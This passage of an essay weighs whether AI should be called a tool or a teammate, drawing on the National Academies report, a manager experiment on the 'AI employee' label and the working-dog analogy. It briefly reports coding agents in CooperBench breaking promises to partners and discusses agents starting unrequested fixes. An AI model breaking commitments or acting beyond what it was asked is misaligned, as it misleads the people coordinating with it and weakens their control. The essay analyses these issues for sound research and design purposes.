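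Shneiderman objects that a computer cannot bear responsibility, so calling it a teammate wrongly suggests that people can share the blame with it. The National Academies committee replied that being a member of a team is separate from controlling it. In a flight crew, for example, one member may have command and make the final decisions. The committee also noted wide agreement among researchers, citing Shneiderman among them, that a person should be in charge of a human-AI team. The two sides therefore agree on who should answer for mistakes but disagree about whether calling a machine a teammate changes how people behave.

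Christopher Miller, who supports the word "teammate", gives one reason to think it might matter. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, put the question to an online group of human factors researchers. Miller, who runs research at a firm in Minneapolis, replied that he blames himself when he hits his thumb with a hammer, but is more likely to blame the machine when a computer or robot does something that harms their joint work.

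Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, looked for this effect among managers in human resources and finance. Of the 1,261 managers they surveyed, 31 percent said their leaders presented AI as employees or teammates, and 23 percent said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that its agent had a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else".

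In the experiment that followed, 813 of these managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same for every group, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It had an effect only among managers whose organizations already put AI agents on their charts. For that group, the second column below adds the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label to the average for the "AI tool" label:

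| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Managers who asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility that they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. The label "human employee" did not produce the same pattern, so these managers were not simply treating ALEX-3 as they would a subordinate. Some of the extra requests for review were also sensible, because the researchers paid managers for asking when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and managers who reviewed the AI employee's work caught fewer errors.

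These results support Shneiderman, but they come from a small group. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked in organizations with AI on the chart, there were only about 60 such managers for each label. Those organizations may also differ from others in ways that explain the pattern, although Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not explain it.

The instructions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. A manager could reasonably check a new tool more carefully than one in use for six months. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not become less accurate with Alex's work. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude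 it.

The working paper reports a 16 percent drop in accuracy when the AI was called an "employee", but only for organizations with AI on the organization chart. Popular accounts left out this limit, the most important one. Three of the paper's four authors are at the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. According to BCG's summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reported that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was called an "employee". The larger figure may come from a different measure or a later analysis. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O'Donnell, 2026) repeated the 18 percent as a finding about people in general, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs.

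The working paper suggests that the word "teammate" may do little harm in a conversation or a research article, but more once an organization has given the machine an official position. Avoiding the word doesn't solve the whole problem, because across all organizations, managers who thought they were checking a tool's work still assigned 14 percent of the responsibility to the AI. Wiles and colleagues recommend that organizations make a particular person responsible for each agent's work and set standards for reviewing it. Both steps would help regardless of what the organization calls the agent.

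O'Donnell fears that organizations will find it convenient to blame an agent for their own decisions. He mentions a bomb strike on a girls' school in Iran that was widely attributed to Anthropic's model Claude, although he sees signs of a series of human errors.

### Copying people

The National Academies committee agreed with Shneiderman that designers should not imitate people. It wanted AI to do what AI does best, such as fast computation, or to take on work that people would rather avoid. It also considered humanlike features misleading.

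The committee argued that a machine can be part of a team without imitating its other members. People, trained dogs and drones took part in the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. A drone that looks for survivors with a camera searches differently from a dog or a firefighter, but it is part of the operation because others need its results and have to coordinate with it.

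Some supporters of machine teammates want machines to resemble people much more closely. The National Academies report describes a proposal by AI researcher Kenneth Forbus that AI should develop as a social organism, with needs and drives of its own. It also quotes a definition by Kevin Wynne and Joseph Lyons, in which a machine is more "teammate-like" the more its operator sees it as altruistic, benevolent and emotive. A designer who followed that definition would have a reason to make the machine seem kind, even if this didn't help anyone do the job.

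The synthetic pilot had a better reason to resemble a person, since the committee makes an exception for machines that stand in for people in team training. But its worst failing was keeping its partners waiting for information, and its designers could have corrected that without making it more humanlike.

Stephanie Tulk Jesso, a participant in the discussion McCarthy started, cited research in which giving a self-driving car a human name and voice increased people's trust in it. She and others worry that humanlike agents could make people ruder or less fair to their human colleagues, because treating machines more like people and treating people less like people may be opposite directions on one scale. This is a reason to be careful with names and voices even when the machine works well.

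The computer scientist Oren Etzioni goes further and objects to the word "partner". In Communications of the ACM, he says that it anthropomorphizes AI, and that only the answers matter with an inhuman partner because it has no feelings to consider. He is right about the feelings, but a correct answer can still arrive too late or in a form the user cannot check. The photographer working with the synthetic pilot needed the right altitude before the aircraft passed the target.

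### Trust in something with nothing to lose

Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may prove untrustworthy and people may reject them as teammates. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite Groom and Nass's point that AI has no "personal needs". People can rely on a human colleague partly because she usually has a job or a reputation to protect.

People may not need moral trust in a machine. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman that separates performance trust, the belief that someone is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that they are sincere and ethical. With machines, people tend to care mostly about performance. Hoffa reports a similar result from an experiment by Harris-Watson's group, in which participants worked with a person they believed was an AI. How competent they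 found this partner mattered more than how likeable, which reverses the usual preference among people.

But performance trust isn't enough when the stakes are high. Wood's example is a system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them. It could do this very reliably without ever accounting for nearby civilians. Another system might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A peacekeeping force and an army fighting another army could reasonably disagree about which one to trust.

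Designers can test a machine for restraint even if it has no sense of self. It is harder to make up for its lack of a personal stake. The coding agents in CooperBench broke promises to their partners, and they had no reputation to lose by doing so. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would give an AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus. Groom and Nass therefore identified a real gap, because machines lack an important reason that human teammates have to keep their word. Tests, records and enforced limits can fill part of that gap, and they give people better grounds for relying on a machine than a feeling of trust would.

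### The comparison with working dogs

Defenders of the word often answer that teams already include members who aren't human. The National Academies committee mentions the birds and mammals that armed forces have long used. Cooke and her colleagues argue similarly in *From Teams to Teamness* (2023) that "we may do better to consider machine teammates as members of another species", a line Cooke quoted in the discussion started by McCarthy. They add that designing a machine to work well with people makes it more human-centred, and that designers can draw on research into how teams form, work and develop. Their wording is so close to the committee's that the two texts are best read as one argument.

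The comparison does show that a team member need not be human or equal to the others. A search dog detects scents that its handler can't, and the two communicate through signals and by watching each other. The dog may not understand what the handler is thinking, but it can respond to what she does. People can call the two partners without implying that the dog shares command of the search.

Wood uses the comparison to propose that people who work with opaque AI in medicine and war see themselves as handlers. His main reason is that trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Training also affects how the animal does a task. A hunting retriever told to fetch something runs straight for it, while a guide dog first makes sure its owner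 is safe.

A handler in Wood's sense would learn when the AI system is likely to fail by helping to train it, seeing its mistakes and trying to trick it. She would then decide when to let it act, and she would be responsible for the results, as a dog handler is when she removes the muzzle. Wood puts the machine on the team to make the person's responsibility clearer, which is almost the opposite of putting ALEX-3 on the chart as an employee.

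Wood himself lists several places where the comparison fails:

- A fault in networked AI can affect many weapons at once, whereas a dog's mistake is usually confined to one situation.
- Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement. AI systems fail because of programming errors, poor or poisoned training data, or enemy interference, so handlers have to look for different warning signs.
- Soldiers should not become as attached to a replaceable machine as they do to a dog. One soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, and another was in tears when he brought one in for repair.

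Wood still hopes that people will eventually regard such systems as genuine collaborators, which will make the attachment harder to prevent.

An army might be able to involve its soldiers in training a weapon, but a company that rents a language model can't send its staff to the developer for months. What its employees learn about the model's behavior may also become obsolete when the supplier replaces it. A dog handler doesn't have this problem. She can also see whether her dog has found someone, but the person responsible for an AI system may not be able to fully judge its legal or medical analysis. If that person can't predict or check the system's work, calling them its handler blames them for something they can't control.

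The comparison is also a weaker defence of the word because everyone knows roughly what a dog can do. A police officer can call her dog a partner without misleading anyone about its abilities. People have had much less experience with AI, and its abilities change quickly, so they may use the word "teammate" to fill in what they don't know about it, as the experiments by Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest.

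### What the defenders call it

The people who want to design machines as team players do not agree on the word "teammate" either. In a discussion that McCarthy started, he calls automation a tool when it needs human supervision, but he would accept an autonomous system as a teammate if it can also coordinate and cooperate. Lyons says that machines can be teammates, but that many are tools that are only sometimes "teammate-like".

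Michael Rayo, who co-wrote the 2025 design heuristics, prefers the term "joint activity". He notes that some researchers call machines team players but not teammates, and that others avoid the language of teams altogether. He considers the word "tool" dangerous because it hides how much a machine affects people's thinking once the machine interprets information for them. For instance, someone using a program that ranks job applications may never look at those at the bottom. The term "joint activity" directs designers' attention to how people and machines detect events, make sense of them and respond, and designers don't have to decide what the machine is.

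Miller defends the word because users already treat complex machines much as they treat people. He wants designers to study when this happens and take account of it. His observation is sound, but it could support either side. If people are inclined to treat a computer as a colleague, a designer could make it behave as they expect, or could keep reminding them that it isn't one. Miller's own tendency to blame the computer is a reason to remind them.

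Stephen Gilbert, who studies human-computer interaction at Iowa State University, thinks the two labels are not very helpful. He cares more about whether people have an accurate idea of what the machine can do. If he introduces his uncle and explains that he has had a stroke and sometimes can't find his words, the listener will be more patient. Similarly, people need to know an agent's plans, assumptions and reasoning, and how those change after an update. Gilbert's approach is useful because designers can test users' understanding by asking them what the machine will do next and comparing their answers with what it does.

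The older literature is also less divided than one citation suggests. The National Academies report lists "Klein, Feltovich, and Woods, 2005" with Groom and Nass among those who made points similar to Shneiderman's. The citation is probably to the *Common Ground* chapter, which appeared in a 2005 book. If so, it is only half right, because *Common Ground* shares Shneiderman's view of what machines lack but keeps the language of teamwork.

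Mica Endsley, who led the committee, defended its position in the same discussion but conceded that very little AI currently acts like a teammate.

*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes replacing both words with "sidekick", a character from popular fiction who does some of the work and helps the hero do the rest. The paper applies the idea to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and claims that it produced design ideas which earlier approaches could not have. This is hard to establish without giving the same problems to designers who are thinking of a tool or a teammate. Shneiderman would probably reject "sidekick", because it is on his list of appealing words that may mislead users.

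The debate has continued in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* that appeared online in June 2025 and in print a year later. The title is about how to build AI, while the abstract is about how people should view it. These questions can have different answers, since a company can build a machine that coordinates well and still tell its staff to regard it as a tool.

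### The same machine under another name

If the name made no difference to the design, supporters of tools and supporters of teammates would ask for the same machine. For much of the specification they do. The National Academies report describes a NATO working group that listed what a person needs for meaningful control over AI. The group was concerned with control, but its conditions correspond closely to what the team-player researchers want:

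| What the person needs for control | Closest property of a team player |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | None; this depends on the person's authority |
| The ability to affect what the system does | Directability |
| Time to engage with the system and change its behaviour | Directability, together with well-timed signals |
| Enough understanding of the situation | Observability |
| The ability to predict the system and the effects of its surroundings | Predictability |

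An engineer could therefore take most of her requirements from either side. The name matters little for the rover planner that NASA redesigned to respect its engineers' choices. Shneiderman could call it a supertool, and Johnson and Vera could call the same software good teaming design.

The two views differ more over initiative, especially when a machine starts work that nobody requested. A smoke alarm also acts without a command, but nobody objects to calling it a tool. The National Academies committee notes that the most successful military teams could identify and begin additional tasks when needed. A coding agent that met this standard might fix a second fault that it found while repairing the first. An engineer who thinks of the agent as a tool will probably want it to report the second fault and wait. If she thinks of it as a teammate, she may be pleased that it went ahead, unless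 the fix unexpectedly disrupts something else. She can settle this by deciding in advance which changes the agent may make without asking.

Negotiating goals raises a similar difficulty. A tool takes its goal from the user, whereas NASA researchers cited by the committee want people and machines to communicate in both directions about goals and the reasons for them. A tool can easily do some of this, for example by showing that a faster route uses more fuel and letting the user choose. The disagreement begins if the machine may refuse a goal or choose its own. Few defenders ask for that, since they want a person to have the final say.

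The largest difference in design is whether the machine models its user. A tool can display its information and leave the user to find what she needs, but a team player has to estimate what she already knows and when she can be interrupted, so it has to collect information about her and will sometimes guess wrong. The experiments with unmanned aircraft show what a team can gain when one member anticipates what the others need, though a fixed reporting rule might provide some of that benefit without modelling the user. The heuristics Rayo and his colleagues published in 2025 leave out user modelling, so even people who design for joint activity can decide against it.

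The words may still lead designers to make these choices differently. The National Academies committee thinks the idea of a team helps designers see the need for coordination and mutual support, while Shneiderman thinks it leads them to model machines on people. A fair test would give similar groups of designers the same job, ask some for a teammate and others for a supertool, and have users work with the results. The label experiments varied only what people read about an AI or its work, so they can't settle this part of the dispute.

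The name's clearest practical effect is on how people assign responsibility. A machine can send the same warnings and accept the same corrections whether its users call it a tool or an employee, but some of the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues checked its work less well when they thought an employee had done it. A company can use research on teams to design the system and still easily avoid that risk by calling the product an assistant and putting the person who answers for its work, instead of ALEX-3, on the organization chart.
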